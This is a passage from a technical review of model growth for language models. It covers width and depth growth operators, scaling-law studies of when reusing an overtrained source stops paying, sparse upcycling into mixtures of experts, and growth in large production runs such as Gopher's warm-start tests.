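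Ma and colleagues then add noise to break the symmetry, and they prove that in the limit of infinite width the noise neither vanishes nor overwhelms what the source model learned. They also propose tuning the noise and the learning rate on a small pair of models and reusing the values for a large pair. They tested this prediction but did not prove it, since formal proofs that μP settings transfer exist only for simple networks. In the tests, the best values stayed about the same as the grown model's width rose from 128 to 2,048.

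The largest experiment doubled the width of a 12-layer GPT-2 model from 1,920 to 3,840. The table shows how much compute, in units of 10¹⁸ operations, the grown model needed to reach the baseline's final loss. The baseline used 37.9 × 10¹⁸ operations.

| Costs included | Compute | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| Grown model only | 6.5 | 83% |
| Grown model and source | 17.2 | 55% |
| Grown model and tuning | 26.2 | 31% |
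| Grown model, source and tuning | 36.8 | 3% |

The last row makes growing look worse than it should, because the table leaves out the compute used to tune the baseline, and tuning on small models takes a smaller share of the total compute as the target gets larger. However, both models trained at a constant learning rate, and the grown model's was about half the baseline's. A lower rate late in training reduces the loss by itself, so it may explain part of the 83%. The target also has about 2 billion parameters by the usual count, and 5 billion training tokens are far too few for a model of that size.

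Lower training loss didn't always mean better accuracy on new data. A widened image network reached a lower training loss than its baseline but was less accurate on new images. Ma and colleagues note that their theory describes training and doesn't predict generalization.

### Copying optimizer state along with layers

Unlike copied neurons, copied layers diverge during training even if they start with the same weights and optimizer state, because they are at different depths and so receive different inputs and gradients.

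Recent work on depth growth therefore copies the optimizer state. *From Growing to Looping* (2026), which studies models grown with MIDAS and LIDAS, describes copying each layer's AdamW averages along with its weights and keeping one continuous learning-rate schedule through every growth step. *UpLoop* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does the same. Bu compared three options when growing the network 10% of the way through training: copying the state to the new layers, starting the new layers' state at zero, and discarding the state for the whole network. All three reached similar final losses, although copying was less stable.

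UpLoop is unusual because it uses the compute saved by growth for extra computation later in training. The model starts at a quarter of its final depth, grows to half depth after 9.7% of the tokens and reaches full depth after 23%. At 44%, it starts running a block of middle layers more than once for each token, which adds computation but no parameters. The shallow stages save about 14% of an ordinary model's training compute, enough to run the model 25% deeper in this way for the rest of training. Total compute and the number of tokens match the ordinary model's.

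With 1.3 billion parameters and 100 tokens per parameter, UpLoop reached a loss of 2.40 and an average score of 27.5 on 22 tests, compared with 2.43 and 23.0 for the ordinary model. Looping contributes to these gains, but a comparison at 370 million parameters helps isolate the effect of growth. A model that trained at full depth before looping used 11% more compute than UpLoop and still had a higher loss, 2.76 compared with 2.74. However, Liang and colleagues finish growing early, so their results provide little evidence about growth at 50% or 80% of a run.

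### How late is too late?

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When and How to Grow?*, used theory to estimate the best time to grow a model, then tested growth at different times. They found that growth can wait until the small model has entered its convergence stage. Their growth operators preserve the model's function exactly, adding width gradually and building new layers from the main weights of neighbouring ones. They report reaching the same result about 1.5 times as fast.

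The right time to grow a model depends on how the small model saves compute, which may explain why these findings seem to contradict the formula in *Stacking Your Transformers*, which recommends growing after less than 1% of the total compute. A small model meant to give the target a head start should stop training once it has learned the most useful things, while one meant to replace some of the target's training steps with steps that take less compute should train for as long as the target can still catch up.

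It is not yet clear whether late growth becomes more valuable at larger scales. Bu found that its advantage increased with scale in models of up to 2 billion parameters. Yu and colleagues also suggest that growth makes loss fall faster with compute, but their evidence is a lower loss at the same compute, which a constant advantage could equally explain. Nobody has tested late growth on a large model trained well past the compute-optimal amount.

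Bu's recipe adds layers to a small model while the learning rate is still high, but a finished model has usually been through its final learning-rate decay. Growing a finished model means raising the rate again, which can undo some of what the model has learned. A model that has already been trained for a long time may also benefit less from further training after growth, an effect known as saturation.

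## Scaling-law studies of when growth stops paying

Liew and Kato (2025), in *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling*, measured saturation with more than 450 training runs. They trained source models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters on web text, then continued training from saved checkpoints. In about half of the runs they grew the model first, usually doubling its parameter count by stacking layers or widening them. In the other half they kept the model the same size and switched the training data to code or mathematics, where saturation was weaker. They compared only runs in which the learning rate had finished decaying, which avoids the most common flaw in growth experiments.

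### A law with an interaction term

The formula that fitted best was

L = A × D₁^(−α₁) × D₂^(−α₂ + α₃ log D₁) + E.

L is the final loss, D₁ is the number of tokens the source trained on, and D₂ is the number of tokens the model trained on after growth. E is the loss that remains however long training lasts, and A sets the overall scale. The factor D₁^(−α₁) represents the benefit of starting from a better-trained source. The size of the exponent on D₂, which is α₂ minus α₃ log D₁, determines how fast the loss falls during further training. Each tenfold increase in D₁ reduces it by the same amount, which slows later progress.

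With α₃ above zero, the later loss curve from a longer-trained source starts lower but falls more slowly, so it converges with the curve from a shorter-trained source. If α₃ were zero, a longer source run would reduce the loss above E by the same factor throughout later training.

Liew and Kato tested the formula by leaving out one run at a time and predicting its loss from the others. When they stacked a 100-million-parameter model to twice its size, the typical error was 0.0028 with the interaction term and 0.0078 without it. For widening, the errors were 0.0028 and 0.0048. A formula that simply added the effects of the two training stages did worse in both cases. The form with the interaction term had already worked for upcycling.

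Liew and Kato also stacked checkpoints from before the final learning-rate decay to test whether raising the rate again contributes to saturation. The interaction term was still necessary, but its coefficient fell from 0.017 to 0.009. This is only weak evidence that raising the rate contributes, because each fit used only about 25 runs and errors in one coefficient can offset errors in another.

### How much slower further training becomes

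A second version of the law adds a term for model size and covers all the sizes at once. For stacking, it has α₁ = 0.087, α₂ = 0.119 and α₃ = 0.003, with natural logarithms. One significant digit is too few for α₃, because the formula multiplies it by two logarithms that are each between about 20 and 30. With exactly 0.003, the law predicts losses about 0.2 too low for a 0.5-billion-parameter model stacked to 1 billion. The table uses 0.00327, which also rounds to 0.003 and gives predictions within 0.003 of four measured losses that span the range of those runs.

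"Reducible loss" here means the part of the loss that depends on the number of training tokens.

| Source's training | Exponent for further tokens | Fall in reducible loss per doubling of tokens | Increase in tokens for a 10% fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion tokens | 0.044 | 3.0% | 11 times |
| 100 billion tokens | 0.036 | 2.5% | 18 times |
| 1 trillion tokens | 0.029 | 2.0% | 40 times |
| 10 trillion tokens | 0.021 | 1.5% | 150 times |
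| No source (training from scratch) | 0.092 | 6.2% | 3 times |

The rows for 1 and 10 trillion tokens are the most relevant to growing a finished commercial model, but they are extrapolations. The longest source runs used about 74 billion tokens.

A longer-trained source still gives a better model early in the grown model's training. Raising the source's training from 10 billion tokens to 1 trillion lowers the reducible loss by 8% when the grown model trains on 1 billion further tokens. The benefit falls to 5% at 10 billion further tokens and 2% at 100 billion. It reaches zero at about 360 billion, and beyond that the law predicts that the longer-trained source produces the worse model.

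### The crossing that did not appear

Liew and Kato looked for this reversal by training grown models for much longer. They stacked 0.5-billion-parameter sources that had trained on 9 to 74 billion tokens, then trained the grown models on up to 258 billion more. After 148 billion tokens, the model from the longest-trained source had a loss 0.0083 lower than the model from the shortest-trained source. After 258 billion, the gap was 0.0043. The estimated error on each loss was about 0.0015, so the curves were converging but had not crossed.

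Liew and Kato also trained a smaller model for longer relative to its size. They stacked a 15-million-parameter source and trained the resulting model on up to 27.7 billion tokens, or about 1,900 per source parameter. The model from the shortest-trained source was ahead by 0.004 after 9.2 billion tokens and by 0.008 after 18.5 billion, but behind by 0.002 at the end. That final difference was smaller than the estimated error, which had grown to 0.006, and they concluded that they had no clear evidence of a crossing.

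The larger experiment may have stopped too early, since the law predicts the crossing at around 360 billion tokens. But that estimate is very sensitive to α₃, and would rise to 3.9 trillion tokens if α₃ were exactly 0.003. The law also predicts the crossing at the same number of tokens for every model size, which seems unlikely. There is good evidence for slower learning, but the claim that a longer-trained source eventually does harm is still a prediction.

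### When training from scratch catches up

For a laboratory that already has a source model, a more practical question is whether growing it beats training from scratch. Liew and Kato compared 1-billion-parameter models grown from 0.5-billion-parameter sources with models of the same size trained from scratch. At small token budgets, the grown model was better whichever source they used. As the budget rose, its loss levelled off and the model trained from scratch overtook it.

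Under the fitted laws, this happens after about 30 billion tokens for the source trained on 9 billion tokens and after about 55 billion for the source trained on 74 billion, or roughly 30 and 50 tokens per parameter. Rounding in the published coefficients could change either estimate by a factor of two.

This comparison leaves out the compute used to train the source. The same formulas imply that the source trained on 74 billion tokens never gives a head start of more than about 11 billion tokens, but training it took as much compute as training the target on 37 billion tokens. Growing would therefore waste compute at every budget if a laboratory had to train the source for this purpose, though it could save compute if the laboratory already had the source.

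Liew and Kato also extrapolated to a 100-billion-parameter source, estimating that growth would remain worthwhile until source and target had each trained on 13 trillion tokens. The published coefficients give nearly the same answer if α₃ is exactly 0.003, but if it is 0.00327, the threshold falls to a few billion tokens. The estimate is too sensitive to this coefficient to be a usable guide to models of that size.

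### Why an overtrained source might learn slowly

During further training, models from longer-trained sources had larger gradient norms. The gradient norm measures how steeply the loss changes as the weights change, so a large value suggests that the source ended in a steep region where an ordinary training step can easily overshoot. Liew and Kato think this may explain why these models are harder to improve.

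The evidence is a correlation. The models already used gradient clipping, which limits the size of the gradient, and still saturated. Lowering the learning rate made the results worse. The size of the weights, the variability of the training curves and the sharpest curvature of the loss showed no clear trend with source training.

They offer a toy model as well, in which the features of language form a tree and deeper features cost more to learn. If the first stage of training makes the tree branch more widely, the exponent for later learning becomes

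λ / (log k + δ log D₁),

where k is the original number of branches at each point and λ and δ are constants. For small changes, this falls in proportion to log D₁, as in the fitted law. The branching rule is an assumption chosen to give that result, so the model doesn't explain why saturation happens. It does suggest a different extrapolation, though. This exponent approaches zero without becoming negative, whereas the fitted law eventually predicts that further training raises the loss.

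### Shrinking, padding and adding noise

Mallik and colleagues instead asked how far an engineer can grow a given source, however long it has trained. Alongside Net2Net's copying they tested a simpler operator, shrink-zero-perturb:

W_target = λ × G(W_source) + noise.

G places the source's weight matrix in a corner of the larger matrix and fills the rest with zeros. The factor λ, set to 0.4, shrinks the inherited weights. The noise is a separate random number for every weight, with a standard deviation of 1/√width.

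Suppose a source matrix with rows (0.5, −1) and (2, 1) is grown to three rows and three columns. Padding it with zeros and shrinking it by a factor of 0.4 gives the rows (0.2, −0.4, 0), (0.8, 0.4, 0) and (0, 0, 0). The operator then adds a different random number to each of the nine entries. At a width of 1,024, these random numbers have a standard deviation of about 0.03.

Without the noise, the new neurons could not start learning. In a test that grew a model from 32 million to 286 million parameters, the final loss was 2.76 with no noise and 2.46 with the standard amount. Even noise with a standard deviation of 0.0001 brought the loss down to 2.50. Shrinking weakens the old neurons' signals, which gives the new ones more influence on the output. Values of λ between 0.2 and 0.4 usually worked best.

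Shrink-zero-perturb is not designed to preserve the source model's function. It applies the same rule to every weight matrix, so attention and normalization need no special treatment. The grown model still recovered the source's loss within a few steps. When Mallik and colleagues grew a 77-million-parameter model to 287 million, shrink-zero-perturb reached a final loss of 1.67, and HyperCloning, which copies neurons, reached 1.69. The gap between them had been more than a full point early in training. This is further evidence that low loss immediately after growth is a poor reason to choose an operator.

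### An upper bound on the growth factor

The language models in these experiments had 14 million to 1.2 billion parameters. All had eight layers, so only the width grew. Mallik and colleagues trained them on 10, 20 or 30 tokens per parameter. They used the same warmup-stable-decay schedule for grown and from-scratch models, lowering the learning rate to zero over the last 20% of training.

To find the limit of useful growth, researchers fixed the target size and compared sources of different sizes at equal compute. They fitted a parabola to the loss as a function of the logarithm of the growth factor g, with training from scratch placed at g = 1. The parabola's lowest point gives the best growth factor. The upper bound is the larger growth factor at which the loss rises back to that of training from scratch. Beyond it, the source makes up so little of the target that its weights no longer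 help.

The table shows their estimates for a 287-million-parameter target trained on 20 tokens per parameter.

| Share of the full run's compute | Best growth factor | Upper bound | Upper bound with source counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17% | 3.5 | 12.4 | 8.3 |
| 52% | 2.6 | 6.1 | 4.2 |
| 76% | 2.5 | 5.3 | 4.0 |
| 88% | 2.4 | 5.0 | none |
| 100% | 2.3 | 4.6 | none |

The bound falls throughout the run because the from-scratch model catches up with the grown models, starting with those grown from very small sources. By the end, growing a model with Net2Net's copying was no longer worthwhile at any growth factor above 1.

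The last column changes suddenly between 76% and 88%, possibly because the learning rate starts its final decay at 80%. A source half the target's size uses about 22% of the target's compute when both train on 20 tokens per parameter. If the analysis simply adds that compute to the grown model's curve, the grown model is only 78% of the way through its own schedule when the from-scratch model finishes. Its learning rate would still be at the maximum, while the from-scratch model's would have fallen to zero. The column may therefore exaggerate how much counting the source's compute hurts the grown model, although the direction of the effect is surely right.

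The bound is also uncertain. When Mallik and colleagues refitted the parabola to random resamples of the data, the bound at the end of the run was 4.2, with a standard deviation of 2.2. Placing training from scratch at g = 1 is awkward too, because a growth factor of 1 would mean continuing to train the source. They acknowledge this and have few measurements at small growth factors to check the curve there.

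They advise a laboratory that can afford only one run to double the model. Doubling is close to the best growth factor in the later rows and well below most estimates of the bound. It also fits reasonably well with the range of 2 to 4 that *Stacking Your Transformers* found for added depth.

### The 20-token rule

Mallik and colleagues also advise using growth mainly at or below 20 tokens per parameter. They base this on separate scaling laws for doubled models and models trained from scratch, each of the form

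L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. In these fits, the advantage of growing shrinks as the number of tokens per parameter rises.

According to the published coefficients, the break-even point rises steeply with model size. Training from scratch catches up with growing a smaller model at about 25 tokens per parameter for a target with 50 million parameters, about 50 for 100 million, and more than 100 for 135 million. For 287 million, it doesn't catch up at any realistic budget.

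That last result is probably an artefact of the fits. They give the grown models a lower irreducible loss, 1.278 compared with 1.395, although both kinds of model have the same architecture and predict the same text. Extrapolating from such fits can make growth look permanently better. Since no run went beyond 30 tokens per parameter and the experiments found no sharp limit at 20, the 20-token rule is best read as cautious advice for small models that grow in width.

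### Larger gains at larger compute budgets

Both studies show that growth helps less the longer a model of fixed size trains. In *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026) instead increased model size and training tokens together, and found that the benefit of growth rose with compute.

Their models run a middle block of layers several times, and the version that did best has separate weights for each pass. Training starts with two passes. Between halfway and four-fifths of the way through, the team copies the trained middle block and continues with four passes. Both stages are part of one run, so the compute total includes the smaller model's training. The team tuned the learning rate and the number of tokens per parameter separately for each design.

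At 10¹⁸ operations, a design without growth needed 1.09 times as much compute to match the grown one, and at 10²⁰ it needed 1.16 times as much. The compute saved by growth therefore rose from 8% to 14%. Growth also helped by about the same factor in a more ordinary transformer.

Chen and colleagues report a larger advantage of 1.55 times over a standard transformer at 10²⁰ operations, and project 2.7 times at 10²⁵, about the scale of a modern training run. Both figures include the benefit of a change to how the network normalizes and reuses its early layers' output, which helps even without growth. Extrapolating the benefit of growth alone at its measured rate across five orders of magnitude would give about 1.35 times at 10²⁵ operations, a saving of 26%.

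The team's explanation is that networks learn simple patterns first and can't use all their depth early on. Larger models are deeper, so training them at full depth from the start wastes more compute. This is consistent with saturation, because the models trained on only 5 to 8 tokens per parameter, far from the overtrained range, and the smaller model was grown before it was finished.

### Can the 700-billion-token run be right as well?

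The 410-million-parameter run in *Stacking Your Transformers* is harder to reconcile with the other studies, which predict that growth stops helping at far smaller training budgets. The run still had a 31% speedup at 700 billion tokens, or about 1,700 tokens per parameter.

The results conflict partly because the speedup is measured in tokens. Loss falls so slowly at this stage that a small difference in loss corresponds to many tokens. Under Hoffmann and colleagues' fitted scaling law, the 31% speedup corresponds to a loss difference of only about 0.01 to 0.02. The speedup was already shrinking by then, but the other studies imply that the stacked model, which was still ahead, should have fallen behind much earlier.

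The direction of growth explains most of the disagreement with Mallik and colleagues. They grew only the width, while the 410-million-parameter model grew in depth. In the earlier comparison of four operators, at about 90 tokens per parameter, stacking layers did better than training from scratch, but every method of adding width did worse. A 20-token rule for width is consistent with both results but provides little information about depth.

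It can't resolve the conflict with Liew and Kato, who also stacked layers. Their 1-billion-parameter experiment closely resembles the 1.1-billion-parameter one in *Stacking Your Transformers*. The table compares the two at about 100 billion tokens. The losses in its right-hand column are estimates from the fitted laws, and rounding could shift the from-scratch figure by about 0.025.

| | *Stacking Your Transformers* | Liew and Kato |
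|---|---|---|
| Target | 1.1B | 1B |
| Source's training | 10B tokens | 9B tokens |
| Growth factor | 4 | 2 |
| Learning-rate schedule | Stopped early | Completed |
| Loss, stacked | 2.15 | 2.23 |
| Loss, from scratch | 2.20 | 2.19 |

Stacking is better by 0.05 in one experiment and worse by about 0.04 in the other. The source models were trained on almost the same number of tokens, so short source training can't explain the difference, though it may help the 410-million-parameter run avoid the worst saturation. The growth factor probably doesn't explain it either, because factors of 2 and 4 both worked well in *Stacking Your Transformers*.

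The disagreement would be larger if every study counted the source model's training. Only *Stacking Your Transformers* does, and counting it would make Liew and Kato's grown models look even worse.

The most plausible remaining explanation is that *Stacking Your Transformers* used unfinished learning-rate schedules, since a from-scratch model might gain more from the final decay than a stacked one. In experiments by Mallik and colleagues, Net2Net's copying similarly lost its last useful growth factors late in training. The source's schedule may matter too. A source taken from early in a long run probably still has a high learning rate, whereas Liew and Kato's standard sources had finished their decay. Their test with undecayed checkpoints gave some sign of weaker saturation.

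Unfinished schedules can't explain every gain from added depth. Kapl and colleagues completed their schedules, and one of their growth methods still matched the baseline with less compute. However, they added layers during a single run rather than restarting a finished model.

A direct test would be to stack a briefly trained source, train the stacked model and a from-scratch model at a constant learning rate, and run a short learning-rate decay from checkpoints of both at 100, 300 and 700 billion tokens. If the stacked model still led after each decay, the 700-billion-token result would hold, and Liew and Kato's law would need a different explanation. Repeating the test with a source whose learning rate had been decayed would show how much of the saturation comes from finishing the source's training.

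## Expanding finished models into mixtures of experts

The operators covered so far increase a network's parameter count and its compute per token by about the same factor. A mixture of experts runs only a few of its experts for each token, so its parameter count can be multiplied while the compute per token rises much less. *Sparse Upcycling* (Komatsuzaki, Lee-Thorp et al., 2022) introduced the basic method for converting a trained dense model into a mixture of experts.

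### From one feed-forward part to several experts

Upcycling makes several copies, for example eight, of a transformer layer's feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. These copies become the experts, and attention stays as it is. Upcycling also adds a router, a small matrix of random weights that scores each expert for the current token. The layer runs the experts with the highest scores, often two, converts their scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and outputs the weighted sum of their results.

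Suppose the original feed-forward part outputs 6, and the router gives the two chosen copies weights of 0.7 and 0.3. The new output is 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 6 = 6. Any choice of experts gives the same result, so the random router doesn't change the output at first. This depends on converting the router's scores to weights after choosing the experts. If the router spreads its weight over all eight experts and then keeps only the top two, their weights can add up to as little as a quarter, and the output shrinks.

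*Scaling Laws for Upcycling Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (Liew, Kato and Takase, 2025) studies models in which each layer has 4 × width² attention weights and 12 × width² feed-forward weights. With eight experts, the layer stores 4 + 8 × 12 = 100 times width², compared with 16 before. With two experts running, a token uses 4 + 2 × 12 = 28 times width². Stored parameters therefore rise by a factor of 6.25 and compute per token by a factor of 1.75. A dense model with 1.1 billion parameters becomes a mixture of experts with 6.8 billion.

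Stored parameters slow training even when a token doesn't use them. *OLMoE* (2024), a report on an open mixture of experts, compares a dense model with a sparse one that has the same 1.3 billion active parameters but stores 6.9 billion in total. The sparse model matched the dense one's performance with a third of the tokens. But it processed 37% fewer tokens per second on each graphics processor, so training was only about twice as fast.

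Many recent models use a larger number of smaller experts. A feed-forward layer adds up contributions from its hidden neurons, so it can be split into halves, A and B, whose outputs add up to the original output. The method in *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) copies each half and gives each A copy the same router weights as a matching B copy. The two highest-scoring experts are then always one A and one B, and with suitable scaling they reproduce the original layer's output. The only extra compute per token is the router's.

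### Making the copies diverge

Copied experts can separate more easily than copied neurons, because the router sends them different tokens and they receive different gradients. The router itself has a slower start. If the chosen experts have weights gᵢ and outputs fᵢ, the layer's output is y = Σ gᵢfᵢ, and its derivative with respect to expert i's score is

gᵢ × (fᵢ − y).

While all the experts are identical, every fᵢ equals y and the derivative is zero. Moving weight from one copy to another doesn't change the output, so the router can't learn from the prediction loss until the experts differ. Developers usually add a load-balancing loss, which penalizes uneven use of the experts and does give the router a gradient.

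It is unclear whether adding noise to the copies helps. Komatsuzaki and colleagues found that a little noise made almost no difference and a lot did harm. Liew and colleagues saw no advantage in preliminary tests, and neither did the *OLMoE* team. More recent methods try to create useful differences between experts. *Marco-MoE* (2026) describes plain copying as an obstacle to specialization and resets part of each expert to random values. *SPRI* (2026) derives the differences by splitting the dense weights with a singular value decomposition. *EMO* (2026) adds experts in stages, on the grounds that a single jump to a large number is too abrupt.

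### Savings from sparse upcycling

Komatsuzaki's team at Google upcycled image transformers and T5 language models, usually replacing half of the feed-forward layers with 32 experts each. When they continued training both the dense and upcycled image models, the dense model needed 58% more training time to gain one percentage point on an image-recognition test, while the upcycled model needed 13% more. Upcycled versions of T5-Base and T5-Large beat their dense counterparts by 1.5 to 2 points on SuperGLUE after 55% and 46% extra training, respectively. Upcycling also did better than copying T5-Base's layers to make a deeper dense model with about the same running time.

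Part of this advantage comes from the mixture-of-experts design, which trains efficiently from any starting point. Comparing the expanded model with a mixture of experts trained from random weights isolates the benefit of reusing the dense model's weights. For T5-Base, the from-scratch model caught up after both sparse models had trained for about 120% of the dense model's original training time.

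If the source's training counts, the upcycled model had used 220% of the dense model's training by then, and the from-scratch model 120%. Upcycling is less efficient well before that point too, since a model upcycled with 50% extra training uses 150% in total, and the from-scratch model is at least as good after 120%. With the source included, upcycling could have been more efficient here only when the extra training was less than 20% of the dense model's.

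*OLMoE* reports that training from scratch overtook upcycling much earlier. The team upcycled OLMo-1B, which had trained on 2 trillion tokens, into a model with eight experts, two of them active. An otherwise identical model trained from scratch caught up after 500 billion tokens, or 25% of the source's token count, and had pulled ahead after about 600 billion. The team suggests that such an overtrained source may leave the upcycled model less room for exploration, but the two experiments also differed in architecture and type of router.

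An upcycled model also inherits the source model's design. OLMo-1B lacked a normalization step that made the team's later training more stable, and its random initialization could not be changed afterwards. The team planned to train on 5 trillion tokens and started from random weights. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) similarly describes upcycling as attractive when a compatible dense model already exists and the further training will be short.

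### The scaling law for upcycling

Liew and colleagues measured these trade-offs with dense models of 15 million to 1 billion parameters. For models with eight experts, two of them active, they fitted a law of the same form that Liew and Kato later used for stacked and widened models. Because of its interaction term, the law predicts slower improvement for models upcycled from longer-trained sources. The researchers attribute this to the copies of an overtrained layer already being close to a good solution, which makes it harder for the copies to specialize.

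To summarize when training from scratch becomes more efficient, they calculated D\*, the number of tokens at which a from-scratch model matches an upcycled one if both sparse models train on D\* tokens and the upcycled model's source had already trained on D\* tokens. For a source with 1 billion parameters, D\* is about 4 billion tokens. Their formula gives about 1.2 billion for a 7-billion-parameter source and 0.4 billion for a 70-billion-parameter one, though these are extrapolations. Nearly every finished model has trained on far more tokens than this, so the law implies that a from-scratch model would catch up with the upcycled one using fewer tokens than the source did.

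A laboratory that already has a source model needs to know when a model trained from scratch would overtake the upcycled one. For the largest source in the experiments, with 1 billion parameters and 74 billion training tokens, the published coefficients imply that this happens after about 40 billion tokens, although rounding could change this by a factor of two or more. Training the source had already taken slightly more compute than that from-scratch run would. For a source trained on 2 trillion tokens, the same coefficients still put the upcycled model ahead by about 0.03 at 500 billion tokens, where *OLMoE* reports a tie. Rounding could also account for that gap, so the law is a poor guide to the crossing point for heavily overtrained sources.

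To use upcycling, a laboratory with no trained model must first spend part of its budget training a dense one. Liew and colleagues searched for the best split of a fixed budget between dense training and upcycled training, and even that split did worse than training one model directly.

### Growing a model that already has experts

A trained mixture of experts already has a router, unlike a dense model being upcycled, which needs a new one. In *Beyond Sunk Costs*, Wang and colleagues add depth to a trained mixture by interleaving copies of its layers, which worked better than stacking them when the source model was well trained. They add width by duplicating the experts, which doubles both the number of experts and the number that run for each token.

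The operator copies each expert's row of router weights along with the expert. Without noise, an expert and its copy always get the same score, process the same tokens and receive the same gradients, so the symmetry problem is worse than in ordinary upcycling. The team therefore adds noise to the copies, with a standard deviation 1% of that of the original weights. After 20,000 more training steps on a model grown from 3 to 6 billion parameters, average accuracy was 45.5% with this noise, 44.5% without it and 44.9% with ten times as much. New experts with random weights did much worse.

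That one-point gain is uncertain, because scores from neighbouring checkpoints often differ by as much. The training loss was about the same with and without noise, which is surprising because the new experts would have added no capacity if the exact copies had stayed identical. Either rounding errors made the copies diverge, or the model had made little use of the extra experts by then.

Duplicating the experts without running more of them gave worse results than doubling both the number of experts and the number run. Running eight of the original 64 experts instead of four helped at first, but progress then slowed. Adding layers generally improved accuracy more than adding experts, and adding both gave similar results in either order.

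Copying layers also did little immediate damage, which the team attributes to where modern transformers apply normalization. When normalization comes before each part of a layer, the residual connection carries the input past the copy unchanged. Doubling the depth of such a model lowered its accuracy from 40.1% to 39.4%. In an older design that normalizes after the residual connection, accuracy fell from 37.4% to 29.1%, close to random guessing.

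### Does a longer-trained source give a better model?

Wang and colleagues also tested how much a source model's earlier training helps. They took 12 checkpoints from one run of the 3-billion-parameter model, doubled the depth of each, and trained each grown model for another 3 × 10²⁰ operations, or about 50 billion tokens. In a second comparison, they held total compute, including the source's training, roughly constant at 1.2 × 10²¹ operations, so models grown from later checkpoints got less training after growth.

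The table shows average accuracy in percent for some of the checkpoints. The last column averages each run's final evaluations, usually six, to reduce noise.

| Source's training | At growth | After the same additional compute | Gain | At about the same total compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (from scratch) | – | 38.8 | – | 45.8 |
| 34B tokens | 35.7 | 42.1 | 6.4 | 47.0 |
| 101B tokens | 39.4 | 46.0 | 6.6 | 47.3 |
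| 168B tokens | 41.1 | 47.0 | 5.9 | 47.0 |
| 235B tokens | 43.9 | 47.4 | 3.5 | 45.7 |
| 268B tokens | 43.3 | 47.8 | 4.5 | 45.4 |
| 369B tokens | 46.4 | 49.0 | 2.6 | – |
| 403B tokens | 46.2 | 48.5 | 2.3 | – |

With the same additional compute, models grown from longer-trained sources were almost always better. The last column shows that growth beat training from scratch by about 1.5 points when the source had used roughly a third of the total compute, but had no advantage when the source had used 80%. A longer-trained source is therefore preferable if it already exists, but these results don't justify training a source for longer in order to grow it. The team's rule of thumb is that the additional compute should be at least of the same order as the source's.

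More prior training can produce a grown model that is better but improves more slowly, so the finding by Wang's team is compatible with saturation. The team measured how good a grown model is after a fixed amount of further training, whereas saturation describes how much it improves with each further token. Both effects appear in the upcycling law. For a 1-billion-parameter source, raising its training from 10 to 100 billion tokens lowers the predicted loss after 40 billion further tokens from 2.19 to 2.13. With the longer-trained source, each further doubling of tokens reduces the data-dependent part of the loss by 4.4% instead of 4.5%.

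The slowdown is tiny in that example, but its size is uncertain. The interaction coefficient is about 0.0008 in the law that covers all model sizes, but 0.008 in a fit to a single 100-million-parameter model.

The shrinking gains in the table are consistent with saturation but don't prove it, since accuracy normally rises more slowly as a model improves, whether or not it has been grown. The last two sources had also completed much of their final learning-rate decay, and raising the rate again may have lowered their accuracy somewhat. The team recommends growing from a checkpoint saved before the decay.

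Komatsuzaki and colleagues instead measured the advantage of upcycling over further dense training. For an image model, this advantage stayed about the same however long the source model had trained. This is also consistent with saturation, because the dense model's progress slows too as it trains.

A real conflict would arise only if longer source training eventually made the grown model worse. Liew and Kato's law for stacked models predicts this after about 360 billion further tokens, though that figure is very uncertain. The upcycling law predicts no reversal at any realistic budget. Wang's team stopped after about 50 billion, too early to test either prediction.

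### Recounting the 70-billion-parameter run

For their largest experiment, Wang and colleagues trained a 17-billion-parameter mixture of experts, doubled its depth and then doubled its number of experts. The last column gives compute in units of 10²¹ operations. The team reported the figure for the source model, and the other two are calculated as 6 × active parameters × tokens.

| Stage | Layers | Experts (active) | Stored parameters | Active parameters | Tokens | Compute |
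|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 28 | 96 (6) | 18.0B | 2.2B | 600B | 7.0 |
| Depth doubled | 56 | 96 (6) | 35.2B | 3.5B | 300B | 6.3 |
| Experts doubled | 56 | 192 (12) | 69.1B | 5.6B | 100B | 3.4 |

Growing the model multiplied its stored parameters by 3.8 and its active parameters by 2.6. The final model averaged 64.17% on the team's tests, compared with 58.55% for the source model at the time it was expanded.

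The paper's main claim is that this score is 10.6% higher in relative terms (6.18 percentage points) than that of a model trained from scratch with the same additional compute. This additional compute excludes the source model's training. The baseline used about 9.7 units of compute, while the grown model used 16.7 including the source's training, or 72% more.

The paper also doesn't give the size of the baseline model, whose score works out at about 58.0%. The detailed results include no 70-billion-parameter model trained from scratch, and the 17-billion-parameter run doesn't match because it had already reached about 59.5% after using 9.7 units. These results therefore don't show how much of the 6.18 points comes from growth and how much from the choice of baseline.

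In one comparison at equal total compute, the team kept training the 17-billion-parameter model until it had used as much compute as all three stages together. It reached 61.71%, which is 2.46 points below the grown model. (The paper's text gives 2.96, but the detailed scores and the stated relative gain of 4.0% both point to 2.46.) For a laboratory that already has such a model and wants a better one, this is useful evidence that growing it can work better than training it for longer. However, the larger model takes 2.6 times as much compute per token to run.

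This experiment doesn't show that growing a 70-billion-parameter model takes less compute than training one from scratch. Testing that would require training the final architecture from random weights with all 16.7 units of compute, enough for about 490 billion tokens. The 3-billion-parameter tests give a rough idea of the result. When the source model used a share of total compute similar to the 42% here, growth beat training from scratch by a little over one point. Both experiments mostly compared models at a constant learning rate, so that lead might change after a final learning-rate decay.

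## Growth in large production runs

Wang, Ding and colleagues had no matching from-scratch baseline for their 70-billion-parameter model, and developers of larger models usually don't have one either. Training the largest model their compute allows leaves too little for a second run from random weights. A report on such a run can show that a growth operator works at scale, meaning that the loss recovers after growth, training stays stable and the finished model is usable, but not how good a from-scratch model would have been with the same compute.

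Developers of large models often change the data and the architecture when they use growth, so benchmark scores don't show how much growth itself helped. Developers also have little reason to publish poor results from growth. The most informative parts of their reports are the smaller comparison runs, when there are any.

### Gopher's warm-start tests

Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Language Models*, introduced Gopher, a DeepMind language model with 280 billion parameters. In an appendix, they tested whether they could train larger models faster by starting from smaller trained ones, which they called warm starting. They required the grown model to be at least as good, after 300 billion tokens, as an equivalent model trained from scratch.

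Interleaving copies of the trained layers made the model deeper, and repeating parts of each weight matrix with a little added noise made it wider.

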